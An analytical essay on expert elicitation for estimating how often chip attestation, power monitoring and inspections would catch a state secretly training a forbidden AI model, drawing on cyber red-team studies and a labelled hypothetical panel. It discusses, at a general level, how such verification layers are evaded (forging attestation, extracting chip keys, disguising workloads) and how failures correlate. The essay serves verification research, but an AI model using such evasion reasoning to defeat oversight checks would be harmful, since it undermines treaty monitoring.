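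Weighting experts by their seed scores can make the combined estimate worse. Suppose one expert takes the historical record at face value, while another habitually allows for sites that nobody has found. Both are asked what share of the known sites were discovered within five years. The first says about 62%, which is correct. The second says 45% and scores worse, although 45% is the right answer to the question that a treaty partner cares about. If the analyst then uses these scores to weight their answers about a future covert data centre, the combined estimate moves away from the truth, and choosing between the two experts at random would have been better.

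The analyst can reduce this problem by stating clearly that the seed questions cover only known sites, so that careful experts don't adjust their seed answers to account for undiscovered ones. The analyst can also look for sites that became known for reasons unrelated to a search, such as a government falling or opening its archives. These sites aren't a random sample, since governments that fall may have been worse at keeping secrets, but they include projects that foreign intelligence missed.

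Using publication dates can also cause an error in the other direction, by making concealment look easier than it was. The public often learns of a site some time after an intelligence agency does, because the agency wants to keep watching it. A site that stayed out of the newspapers for eight years may have been secret from the rival government for only two. Since nobody knows the size of either error, it would be unwise to assume that they cancel out.

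### What a good score is evidence of

A good score is only moderate evidence that an expert will do well, even on questions exactly like the seeds. Cooke calculated the chances for a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten seeds, this expert has a 46% chance of passing the usual 5% test and a 14% chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated one. With five seeds, the chance of scoring higher is 24%.

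Suppose a quarter of the specialists are well calibrated and pass the test 95% of the time, while the rest are overconfident to this degree. With ten seeds, about 41% of those who pass will be well calibrated. That is a useful improvement on 25%, but most of them will still be overconfident. Real panels are somewhat easier to sort, because many experts are much worse than this. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, more than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. A dozen seeds are usually enough to identify experts who score this low.

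Good calibration is also different from knowledge of the subject. Cooke illustrates this with two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on a thousand days. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 5% of the days to which A gives a 5% chance, on 15% of the days to which A gives 15%, and so on. It always rains when forecaster B gives a chance above 50% and never when B gives a chance below 50%. B can tell exactly which days will be wet but is poorly calibrated, because it rains on all the days to which B gives, for example, a 55% chance.

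Cooke uses the example to argue against scoring rules that rank B above A, since B's stated probabilities are wrong. But a government choosing between verification schemes might learn more from someone like B, who could tell it which checks a state would defeat. With a long enough record, an analyst could correct B's numbers by reading every 55% as near certainty, but no correction would give A the knowledge that B has. A treaty panel won't have a thousand days of results, so it may have to identify people like B by their arguments.

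An analyst who distrusts all the available seed questions might have the experts rate each other instead, but such ratings have the same weakness as reputation. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which the experts' ratings of each other didn't match their performance. Seed questions with known faults are probably still a better guide, if the analyst doesn't rely on them too heavily.

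A good score on the seed questions is reasonable evidence that an expert knows how to state uncertainty on similar questions. It is much weaker evidence that she knows how often a state with a secret method would escape detection. The evidence weakens as questions become less like the seeds, so an analyst shouldn't apply one set of weights to the whole problem. If the panel has divided the problem into steps, performance weights may be justified for a meter's error rate on workloads that a red team has disguised, because the seeds can test almost the same thing. The seeds give hardly any reason to prefer one expert to another on the probability that a state has a method no red team has tried. For that step, the analyst should keep every expert's answer, including those of experts who failed the seeds, and publish the experts' reasons.

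## How security and intelligence estimates have fared when checked

Computer security specialists already make judgments much like those a treaty panel would make, such as how often an opponent will get past a defence and how often a monitor will notice. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm collected such estimates from several panels, and in one case they could compare the estimates with what attackers then did.

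### Estimates made in place of measurements

Much of this work deals with remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine over a network. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked experts how often such attacks would succeed in 24 scenarios and used Cooke's classical model to combine their answers. The estimated success rate ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers, depending on the protective measures, and from 43% to 67% for attacks on users' computers.

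A second study is closer to the treaty problem because it is about detection. An intrusion-detection system watches a computer or network and alerts staff to signs of an attack, much as a power meter might alert an inspectorate. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts*, Sommestad, Holm and colleagues (2014) asked 165 specialists about 24 scenarios and again used Cooke's weights. The specialists thought that having a system at all mattered most, followed by whether staff had tuned it to its surroundings. They thought an up-to-date list of known attack patterns mattered less than whether the weakness under attack was already well known and could be patched. If they are right, a treaty monitor's performance against known evasion methods is a poor guide to its performance against a state with a secret one.

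Both teams turned to experts because measurements were scarce. Sommestad and colleagues describe detection experiments as difficult and costly. Without measured rates for the 24 scenarios, nobody could tell whether 15% or 67% was right.

### One prediction and 169 attacks

The one direct comparison comes from Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which six teams each defended a network built to resemble critical infrastructure and a 16-person red team attacked all six networks. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) reports on a questionnaire that 15 people completed before the exercise began. The description of the sample suggests that none of them came from the red team, so they were probably defenders judging attacks on their own networks. For each of eight scenarios, they gave a single number for the probability that an attack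 would succeed.

Only one of the eight scenarios matched the machines in the exercise. The average estimate for that scenario was 81%, but the attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33%.

The individual answers ranged from 50% to 99%, and all were too high. Holm and colleagues conclude that a weighting scheme such as Cooke's would probably have improved the prediction. It could have reduced the error, but no set of weights could have brought the average below 50%, which was still 17 points too high. Asking for ranges might have helped more. Respondents later requested the chance to give distributions, and an expert who answered 70% with a 5% quantile of 30% would at least have allowed for the result.

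Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire's wording, which did not define "an attack." Some experts may have pictured a single try, and others a series of tries with adjustments in between. The red team took over each of the seven systems in the comparison at least once, so on the second reading the success rate was 100%. An estimate of 81% is therefore far too high if "an attack" means a single try, but somewhat too low if it means a series.

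Which reading suits a treaty depends on what happens when an attempt fails. In the exercise, the red team could simply try again. A state that fails to falsify a chip's report may give itself away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of alerting the inspectorate. If the attempts are independent, successes go unnoticed, and the state keeps trying until it succeeds or the inspectorate notices, then it gets away with the violation with probability

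$$E = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

With the observed rate and the experts' average estimate, this gives:

| Chance that a failed attempt is noticed | State gets away with it if 33% of attempts succeed | State gets away with it if 81% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 33% | 81% |

The experts' error matters a great deal if failed attempts are conspicuous, but hardly at all if they nearly always go unnoticed, because a patient state can then keep trying until it succeeds. A treaty panel would have to estimate both how often attempts fail and how often failures are noticed, and the exercise tested only the first kind of estimate.

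The scenario also assumed that the attacker could already use the targeted service as an ordinary user, which the red team could not do on every machine it attacked. For the same scenario without that access, the experts' average was 52%. A fair prediction for this mix of machines would lie between 52% and 81%, still well above 33%.

### Counting attempts with the monitor itself

The 33% is less certain than it looks because the number of attempts had to be inferred from alarms, a problem that would also affect a treaty. Holm and colleagues ran the recorded traffic through an intrusion-detection system, which raised about 3 million alarms. Only about 100,000 of these came from the attackers' own machines, and most of the rest were probably false. About 19,000 of the 100,000 matched the type of attack in the questionnaire. The researchers then merged alarms that concerned the same target and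 came within 30 seconds of each other, which left 169 attempts.

They counted successes differently, from the red team's screen captures and observers' notes, so an attack that the detection system missed was recorded if it succeeded but not if it failed. If the system missed half of all attempts, the true success rate was about 17%, and the experts did even worse than it seems. Harmless probing that set off an alarm would have the opposite effect, making the recorded success rate too low.

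An inspectorate would find it even harder to count attempts, because a cheating state would not hand over records of them. Organisers of a red-team trial can avoid this problem by having the attackers log every attempt, including failures, independently of the monitor being tested.

Success rates also varied widely between machines that counted as the same scenario. The red team got into one such machine in 7 of 9 attempts (78%) and into another in 1 of 18 (6%). That gap is wider than the whole range that the 2012 panel gave for servers with different protective measures. Holm and colleagues infer that their three variables left out something important. When they asked the experts what was missing, no two respondents named the same thing.

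This is a reason for a treaty panel to ask about particular equipment. The category "a data centre with power meters" may include sites where evasion is easy and sites where it is nearly impossible, so a 40% detection estimate for the category could be accurate as an average but wrong for every site in it.

### Which specialists to believe

The most accurate respondent had 13 years of professional experience and rated their own competence at 3 out of 5. Many of the others had more experience or rated themselves more competent.

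That result could be a fluke of one exercise, but a larger study supports it. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, analysed four cyber security surveys with 271 participants. They found no significant correlation between calibration and either experience or how highly people rated themselves, although people who thought they knew more than others tended to have more experience.

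A weak correlation could still exist. If the surveys were equal in size, with about 68 people each, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.24 to be significant at the 5% level. But an organiser who picks a panel by seniority is hoping for a much stronger correlation than that.

Agreement with other experts was a better indicator of calibration. The correlation between the two averaged 0.41 across the four surveys, so agreement accounted for about a sixth of the variation in calibration. Holm and colleagues consider agreement a reasonable substitute when nobody can measure calibration directly.

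This rule makes sense when most specialists know roughly the right answer and those who disagree with them are mistaken. It would be dangerous for a question about concealment, because an engineer who knows an unpublished way to defeat chip attestation will disagree with nearly everyone.

The exercise also gives some grounds for caution. The experts agreed much more closely about scenarios in which the attacker started with a user's access than about the others. The scenario that could be checked was in the group they agreed on more closely, and they were slightly more confident about it than about any other, yet they missed by 48 points.

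### Half a million routes, and the ones the attackers took

Since a state will look for the weakest route, an analyst might prefer to list the routes and calculate which ones are open. Network defenders do this with attack-graph tools, which take a description of a network and its known weaknesses and compute every chain of steps an intruder could use to reach each machine.

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested one of the best-known tools, MulVAL, on 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations. Two teams, one of security researchers and one from the Swedish armed forces, attacked the networks for 48 hours. The tool had found 495,360 routes. Its verdicts on whether an intruder could take full control compare with the results as follows:

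| MulVAL's verdict | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

Machines that the tool had rated impossible to compromise were more than three times as likely to be compromised as the others. Read as predictions, the tool's verdicts were wrong for 108 of the 199 machines. Predicting that no machine would be compromised, which requires no knowledge of the networks, would have been wrong for 40.

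That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a takeover can be possible without two teams managing it in two days. The 34 takeovers of "impossible" machines are the more serious failures. In each case, the attackers used a weakness that the scanning software had failed to report. But when Sommestad and Sandström added the missing weaknesses by hand, the tool got only 7 of the 34 right. The other 27 were still wrong because the tool's rules allowed an outside attacker only limited control of a machine.

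The inputs came from configuration files, firewall settings and the scanner, not from an elicitation, so the result is not evidence about how well experts estimate probabilities. The nearest thing to an expert judgment was the designers' rule about limited control, which was wrong for every weakness the scanner had missed. The test is better evidence about the plan of estimating each route separately and calculating the rest. Even a correct calculation can give bad answers if the list is incomplete or one general assumption is false.

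The errors were also far from independent. A single weakness that the scanner missed let the attackers into 24 of the 40 machines they took over. Analysts who treated the 199 machines as separate tests would greatly overestimate how much evidence they had for or against the tool. Treaty verification would face the same problem if thousands of chips shared one design, because a flaw in that design would appear in every data centre at once.

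The attackers captured 34 of the 40 machines (85%) by routes that weren't on the tool's list. A human panel might well do better, because the attackers used only publicly known methods and a specialist could have named the missing weaknesses. But a state wouldn't limit itself to publicly known methods.

After adding the missing weaknesses by hand, an analyst could get the tool to flag all 40 by counting a machine as vulnerable whenever an intruder could gain any control of it. But the tool then also flagged the vast majority of the machines that survived. Similarly, experts who respond to a missed route by rating every site as evadable would never miss another, but a government couldn't use their answers to decide where to put its inspectors.

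### An attacker who can't adjust

Tests without a live opponent can give a very different impression. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) report 1,223 attempts with ready-made attacks, which they chose using automated scans and carried out by a fixed procedure. Eight attempts succeeded (about 0.7%), all with the same attack. They conclude that attacks on servers are still too complicated for novices who can't tune them to the target.

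The red team at the Baltic exercise succeeded about fifty times as often. The machines were different, so skill doesn't explain the whole difference, but one would expect specialists to succeed more often when they can watch an attempt fail and change it.

The 0.7% result doesn't refute the panel's estimates of between 15% and 67%, because the panel wasn't asked about novices following a script. It does show that a measured rate can be badly misleading when the attacker in the test is weaker than the one experts are asked about. If a laboratory runs a standard set of disguises past a power monitor without letting anyone adjust them, it will get a precise detection rate, and experts who learn that rate may anchor on it. The rate would be most useful as an upper limit on the monitor's detection rate against a state.

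### Intelligence on hidden programmes

Intelligence analysts would bring a treaty panel experience with governments that hide things, which computer specialists lack. Their record is harder to score, because an analyst who judges that a country has no secret weapons plant may never learn whether she was right. Anyone can check an analyst's calibration after a few hundred forecasts that resolve by a set date, such as a forecast that a government will fall before December.

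Iraq is a rare case in which outsiders could later check earlier assessments on the ground, which they did twice. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. After the war, inspectors uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme so large that it surprised foreign governments as well. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles of either.

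The agencies erred in opposite directions over the same country, and the memory of the first error may have contributed to the second. But two cases remembered because they were failures can't establish an error rate, and nobody could check the estimates until a war had opened the country. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong on about one in ten of their 90% judgments. A small sample can also make a poorly calibrated agency look accurate. If an agency's 90% judgments were right only 70% of the time, it would still have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

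When an agency can check its estimates only against the sites it discovers, they can look accurate even if they are far too low, and collecting more cases doesn't solve this. Suppose an agency gives each of 20 countries a 10% chance of having a covert data centre, so it expects to find two. Six countries have one, but searchers find only two of the six. The agency looks perfectly calibrated because the number found matches its prediction, even though it underestimated the number of sites by a factor of three. This can't happen with forecasts of elections or coups, because their outcomes become known, so a good record on those forecasts doesn't show that estimates of hidden sites are free of this error.

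The IAEA's sampling formula covers only listed items, so it gave no probability of finding a plant that Iraq hadn't declared. An expert can estimate that probability, but checking the estimate would require a set of hidden plants whose true number was known. A government could create a small test set for AI by running computing loads at a few of its own sites without telling anyone in its analytical service which ones, and asking the analysts to estimate their probability of detection before they start looking.

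### Distance from the treaty case

The evidence differs from a treaty in who the opponent is, what resources the opponent has and who finds out what happened:

| Case | Opponent | Time and methods | Who learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic exercise, Holm and colleagues | 16 specialists who could adapt | One exercise | The organisers |
| Attack-graph test, Sommestad and Sandström | Two specialist teams who could adapt | Two days, public methods only | The organisers |
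| Ready-made attacks, Holm and Sommestad | A fixed procedure | No adjustment | The researchers |
| Iraq's weapons programmes | A government | Years, secret methods | Everyone, after a war |
| AI treaty | A government | Years, secret methods | Perhaps only the violator |

The Baltic exercise is the only case in which anyone compared experts' numerical probabilities with the results of an adaptive attack. Its experts had seen the network's design beforehand and would be working on it themselves within days, and their opponents didn't have a year to build a replica. A treaty panel would probably do worse because it would lack these advantages and would have to judge a facility from a written description, against an agency whose methods it doesn't know.

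In other respects, the exercise made accurate estimates harder than a proper elicitation would. Anyone on the teams could answer, including one respondent who claimed no expertise. Respondents answered no seed questions, gave no ranges, and did not discuss what counted as an attack. If the mismatch over user access had affected every machine, it would account for 29 of the 48 points by which the panel missed. A short discussion of the kind that SHELF and IDEA require might have exposed both that mismatch and the ambiguity about repeated tries. Discussion would have been much less likely to remove the whole error, because every respondent erred in the same direction.

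The direction of that error comes from one scenario in one exercise, and it reverses if "attack" means a whole campaign, so it would be a mistake to correct for it by assuming that security experts generally overrate attackers. A treaty panel's organisers have better reason to widen the experts' ranges than to shift them.

The evidence is also old. The Baltic exercise took place in 2010 and the attack-graph test in 2012, and both attack and defence have changed since. Asking experts for forecasts would add little to the cost of a new exercise. When a government or laboratory has a red team test a set of power meters or a chip's attestation, the organisers can hand out a questionnaire on the first morning. It should define an attempt, specify what the attackers may use, and ask for quantiles. The specialists who answer would then have at least one scored forecast from a case where someone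 was trying to beat the check.

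## A worked elicitation for three verification layers

A government may have to decide on a treaty before any red team has tested the verification equipment, but it can convene an expert panel in the meantime. The panel in this section is hypothetical. Its members, their answers and scores, and the treaty they judge are invented, and only figures with a named source are real. The arithmetic shows which of the organisers' choices would change the result.

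### The violation and the question

In the scenario, a state trains a forbidden model on 20,000 H100-equivalents for a year while chip attestation, power monitoring and on-site inspections are all in force. The organisers first have to decide where the chips are, because attestation covers only chips enrolled in the scheme. They put the chips in a declared data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents, where the state forges the chips' reports and passes the run off as permitted work. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so the forbidden run would draw about 26 MW.

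An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the state achieves 40% of that, the cluster performs about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in the year. Koopmanschap and Barten list the strict limits that four proposed agreements place on a training run, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The run would violate two of those agreements and comply with the other two. The organisers assume a limit of $10^{26}$ and tell the panel that the inspectorate sets its alarms so that it wrongly accuses a complying state in at most 1% of years.

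The question for the first layer is: "Imagine 100 states that each start this violation on 1 January 2027, with a major power's budget and full knowledge of the published rules. In how many cases would the inspectorate conclude from attestation alone, by 31 December, that there had been a violation?" The panel answers the same question about power monitoring and inspections separately.

Before the experts answer, the organisers write down the whole procedure and deposit it with both governments. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers running rare-disease trials, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering an elicitation in advance. The written procedure should include the rule for combining answers. Otherwise the organisers could look at the answers and then choose the rule that gives the result they want.

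### Choosing ten people

The panel has two specialists each in chip security, power, inspection and intelligence, plus two people who attack such systems professionally. Ten is at the top of the usual range. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that they all agreed on few points, one of which was that a panel should have five to ten experts.

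Finding these people is harder than in most fields. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a two-step procedure from an air pollution study. The organisers asked scientists with at least two relevant publications to nominate experts, then invited those with the most nominations. On a treaty panel, this would favour academics and miss people whose employers forbid them to publish. Bojke and colleagues also warn that experts may recommend people much like themselves, and suggest working from a matrix of the profiles needed. For this panel, the matrix could have the three layers as rows and "builds it", "operates it" and "attacks it" as columns. The organisers could then look for experts to fill any empty cells.

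No member knows all three layers well. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that experts assessing two flame retardants complained that the questionnaire let them state "very low confidence" but not that a question was outside their expertise, a distinction they considered very important. Members of the treaty panel can therefore mark a question as outside their expertise. Seven do so for attestation, which leaves the designer of the attestation scheme, an academic who studies chip security, and one of the attackers. A real panel should recruit at least two more experts for this layer, but three answers keep the arithmetic short.

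### Who gains from which answer

The designer will benefit if governments adopt the scheme, so she has a reason to give a high detection probability. The attacker's company sells security tests and would get more work if the panel thought the scheme weak. An official has a reason to answer high if their government wants the treaty, or low if it wants an excuse to refuse it. An inspector might answer low in the hope of a bigger inspectorate.

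The effects of such interests are hard to predict. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* combines three studies in which experts forecast the cost of nuclear power in 2030. Industry experts gave forecasts 32% higher than those of academics, although they might have had an interest in making nuclear power look cheap. Public-sector experts were 14% higher than academics, and Americans were 22% lower than Europeans. Industry experts may have known more about overruns, or they may have hoped for subsidies. The organisers can use declared interests to decide whose answers to examine closely, but not how far to adjust them.

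The organisers keep the designer on the panel, but they make sure that other members have no connection with her scheme, and they will publish the result with and without her answer. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* mentions a medical study with a stricter rule, which chose only experts who had not helped develop the product. In a field as small as AI verification, that rule would remove many of those who understand the equipment.

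They also need a record of each decision. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is a useful model. According to EFSA's *External experts*, its experts must keep detailed declarations of interest up to date, and the agency publishes them. At a 2014 meeting on expert elicitation, O'Hagan declared a short consultancy applying the Sheffield method, and the minutes record both the interest and EFSA's judgment that it was not a conflict. But when Uttley, Falzon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies that used experts to assess medical treatments, in *Expert opinion in decision-making*, they found that information about conflicts was frequently missing. They count intellectual and institutional interests as well as financial ones. The academic on the treaty panel has none of her own money at stake, but she has an intellectual interest because she has argued in print for ten years that chips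 like these are insecure.

Intelligence officers may also be reluctant to contradict their own government if it has already called the treaty verifiable. The organisers of a study of genetically modified crops struggled to recruit regulators, partly because the regulators were uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment. An officer with similar concerns would find it easier to disagree in a private, unsigned answer.

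### Secrets and the evasion briefing

Some of the best evidence will be classified. Baker and colleagues' main list of challenges omits the research problems for whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, partly because their work was unclassified. A panel that works only from open sources would have a similar gap.

The organisers deal with this by running the exercise twice. All ten experts first answer from an open dossier, and the four with clearances then answer again after a secret briefing. An official outside the project checks the interests of anyone whose name must stay secret, and the public version gives the number of people who declared each kind of interest.

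Publishing both sets of answers would be risky. If the open panel estimated that attestation would catch 60 violations in 100 and the cleared members estimated 20, the state would learn that its opponent knew of a serious weakness, and might guess which one. The cleared results therefore go only to the government that supplied the secrets. Readers of the public version learn that a classified exercise took place, but not whether its answers were higher or lower. The drawback is that they can't tell whether the published figure is still the government's best estimate. Each government would also have to run its own cleared panel, since neither would brief the other's experts.

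Every member also needs a briefing on evasion, because a power engineer may never have thought about how someone would deceive a meter. The experts first write down, alone, every method they would try. They then read a list compiled by the two attackers, and the organisers add any other methods the experts thought of. If the experts read the list first, most would probably just comment on it. A vivid account of one attack can make it seem more likely than it is, so the dossier describes each method and the defence against it in equal detail.

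### Two rounds on attestation

The experts next answer 15 seed questions, including several about equipment that a red team has tried to deceive. They then give private quantiles for each layer, discuss their reasons and answer privately again. The central estimates for attestation, as shares of violations caught, change as follows:

| Expert (all figures invented) | First answer | Second answer |
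|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Academic | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Designer | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The average hardly changes, but the academic lowers their estimate by 15 points after hearing how the attacker would extract a chip's secret key. It is unclear whether such revisions usually improve accuracy. In experiments with simulated patients, Bojke and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in accuracy between people who revised their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers and those who didn't. Unlike the academic, though, those participants saw only a summary and heard no argument.

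### Three rules and three results

Under the plan, the organisers compute the pooled figure in three ways. The first is the plain average, which weights the experts equally. The second converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. The three experts' log-odds are −1.39, 0.41 and 2.94, which average 0.65. The third weights the experts by their performance on the seeds, which gives 0.7 to the attacker, 0.3 to the academic and zero to the designer.

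| Rule | Calculation (invented answers and weights) | Attestation catches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.58 |
| Average log-odds | 0.65, turned back into a probability | 0.66 |
| Performance weights | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.95 | 0.32 |

If deterring the state requires a detection probability above 50%, attestation alone would be enough under the first two rules but not under the third, even though the experts' opinions are the same in all three rows.

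The plain average is easy to explain, and Bojke and colleagues recommend it for medical decisions. If all the experts agree on how strong a new red-team result is, averaging log-odds gives the organisers the same answer whether they update each expert's estimate or only the pooled figure. But this rule is very sensitive to answers near 0 or 1. If the designer had said 0.99 instead of 0.95, the plain average would have risen from 0.58 to 0.60, and the log-odds figure from 0.66 to 0.77. An expert with an interest in the outcome could therefore move the result by 11 points with a change that looks trivial. Performance weighting gives the designer no weight, but 15 seed questions may not be enough to justify that.

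The average also depends on who is on the panel. Without the designer, equal weights give 0.40. If two of her former students joined and also said 0.95, the average of the five would be 0.73, though the organisers would have learned almost nothing new. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) presents a statistical model that groups experts by background and allows for closer agreement within groups than between them. A rougher remedy is to average the designer and her students first and count the result as one expert's estimate, which brings the panel average back to 0.58.

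### Why the individual answers have to appear

The experts' disagreement is more useful to a government than the figure of 0.58. The facilitator asks each expert what share of violations attestation would catch if the state could not extract the chips' secret keys, and what share if it could. All three say about 97% in the first case and 5% in the second. They differ only on the chance that the state can extract the keys, which the attacker puts at 84%, the academic at 40% and the designer at 2%.

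The experts therefore disagree about one fact, which a laboratory can investigate by giving a well-funded team some of the chips and six months. Averaging their estimates hides this, whatever the weights. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river restoration, similarly argues that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work out the consequences of each view separately than to combine them.

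### When beating one layer helps with the next

For the other two layers, the panel settles on 50 violations caught in 100 for power monitoring and 70 for inspections. Attestation is close to 60 under equal weights. The chances of missing a violation are then 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.06,$$

so the combined detection probability is 94%.

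Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but the multiplication is valid only if a state's success against one layer is no evidence about how it will do against the next. The panel doubts that this condition holds, for two reasons. A state that can forge attestation reports probably has a capable intelligence service, which will also be good at deceiving meters. The layers also share a weak point because analysts compare the meter readings with the declared workload, so a state that has forged a convincing record of that workload has falsified what the readings are checked against.

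The panel therefore estimates how often a state that has evaded the earlier layers would also evade the next. The chance of evading attestation remains 0.4. The chance of evading power monitoring rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for states that have evaded attestation, and the chance of evading inspections rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for states that have evaded both earlier layers. The chance of evading all three layers nearly triples, to $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.168$, and the detection probability falls to about 83%, although the panel's estimates for each layer on its own haven't changed.

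The pooling rule matters more once the layers are dependent:

| Rule for attestation (invented figures) | Combined detection, independent layers | Combined detection, dependent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights, 0.32 | 90% | 71% |
| Equal weights, 0.58 | 94% | 83% |
| Average log-odds, 0.66 | 95% | 86% |

The results differ by only 5 points when the layers are independent, because the other two layers make up for most of a weakness in attestation. The difference grows to 15 points when the layers are dependent. The same calculation using each expert's own estimate for attestation gives 66% for the attacker, 83% for the academic and 98% for the designer.

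### Asking for a conditional probability

"What is the probability of evading power monitoring given evasion of attestation?" is an awkward question for someone who doesn't work with probabilities. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) summarises advice from the statisticians Kadane and Wolfson to ask experts about things they could observe, first without conditions and then given some hypothetical data. In *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010), the expert similarly estimates the risk that a machine will break down before a certain date, given that it was still running at an earlier one.

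The facilitator does this with counts, asking, "You said that 40 of the 100 states would get past attestation. What sort of states are those 40, and how have they done it? How many of them would also get past the meters for the whole year?" The panel says 28. The facilitator then asks how many of those 28 would get past the inspectors, and the panel says 17. If the layers had been independent, the counts would have been 40, 20 and 6.

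The facilitator then checks the panel's answers for consistency. The panel said earlier that 50 of the 100 states would get past the meters. If 28 of these also got past attestation, the other 22 must be among the 60 that attestation caught. The facilitator asks whether 22 of those 60, or about a third, could have deceived the meters if nobody had read the attestation alarms. Experts who think 22 is far too high or too low have to change one of their earlier answers.

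The facilitator also asks for the reason behind each increase, because different causes have different remedies. Analysts could remove the shared weak point by checking the meter readings against something other than the state's declaration, but that would not counter a capable intelligence service.

Some panels will not manage this. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes methods for eliciting dependence as underdeveloped, and suggests that analysts who can't defend any assumption about it should calculate the widest possible range. In this example, the chance that all three layers miss can't exceed 0.3, the smallest of the three miss rates, and could be as low as zero, so the detection probability is between 70% and 100%. If the panel agrees only that beating one layer never makes the next one harder to beat, the range narrows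 to between 70% and 94%, with the figure for independent layers as its upper limit.

The 83% may also be an average over very different states. It is consistent with the following split, among others:

| Invented figures | Share of states | Evade attestation | Evade meters | Evade inspections | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 30% | 90% | 87% | 69% | 46% |
| Poorly prepared | 70% | 19% | 34% | 13% | 99% |

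A government negotiating with a major power would care mainly about the first row. The facilitator can ask about the two groups directly, which some experts may find easier than answering conditional questions.

Dependence also limits what a government gains by adding checks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute survey that followed three weeks of research, argues that layered defences favour the inspectorate because a secret violator loses if it is caught even once. That is true, but an added layer helps less if it tends to miss the same violations as the others. A fourth layer that independently missed half of the remaining violations would reduce the chance of escape from 17% to 8%. If states that had beaten the first three layers would beat the fourth 90% of the time, the chance would fall only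 to 15%.

### An expiry date

The panel's estimate for attestation assumes a certain level of hacking skill, and AI is changing that level quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would need. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

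The tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year if the doubling time is eight months, and 5.9 times as long if it is 4.7 months. These figures don't translate directly into a chance of breaking attestation. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it says its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws. But an estimate based on attackers' abilities in late 2026 is unlikely to hold in 2028.

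To set a date, the panel needs to say how fast its estimate will decay. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) presents a model of secret weapons programmes in which the odds of detection depend on whether concealment or detection technology is ahead, with an assumed 50% chance when they are level. The treaty panel borrows this idea and judges that each doubling of attackers' AI capability will lower the log-odds of detection by attestation by 0.5, after allowing for better defences. Like the others, this number is invented, and a real panel would give a range.

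After a year, the share of violations that attestation catches would fall from 60% to 41% if the doubling time is eight months, or to 30% if it is 4.7 months. If the other layers' conditional rates stay the same, the combined detection probability would fall from 83% to 75% in the first case and 70% in the second. If a government needs at least 75% to sign, the estimate would meet that threshold for nearly 13 months at the slower pace and a little over seven months at the faster one.

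Seven months is shorter than the violation in the scenario, so the experts have to consider what attackers will be able to do throughout 2027. The estimate applies only to violations that start by the expiry date. If a panel had set that date using the November 2025 trend, it would have had to choose an earlier one after three months. The organisers therefore list events that end the estimate early, such as a published method of extracting the chips' keys or a new measurement of AI capability well above the trend. The release of a new model is a poor trigger by itself, because AISI got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the first one it tested.

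Power monitoring will become less effective for a different reason. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. On newer chips, the same forbidden run would draw about 16 MW after one year and 10 MW after two, making it harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a large data centre's power use. The panel could give each layer its own date and apply the earliest one to the combined figure.

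### The contents of the final report

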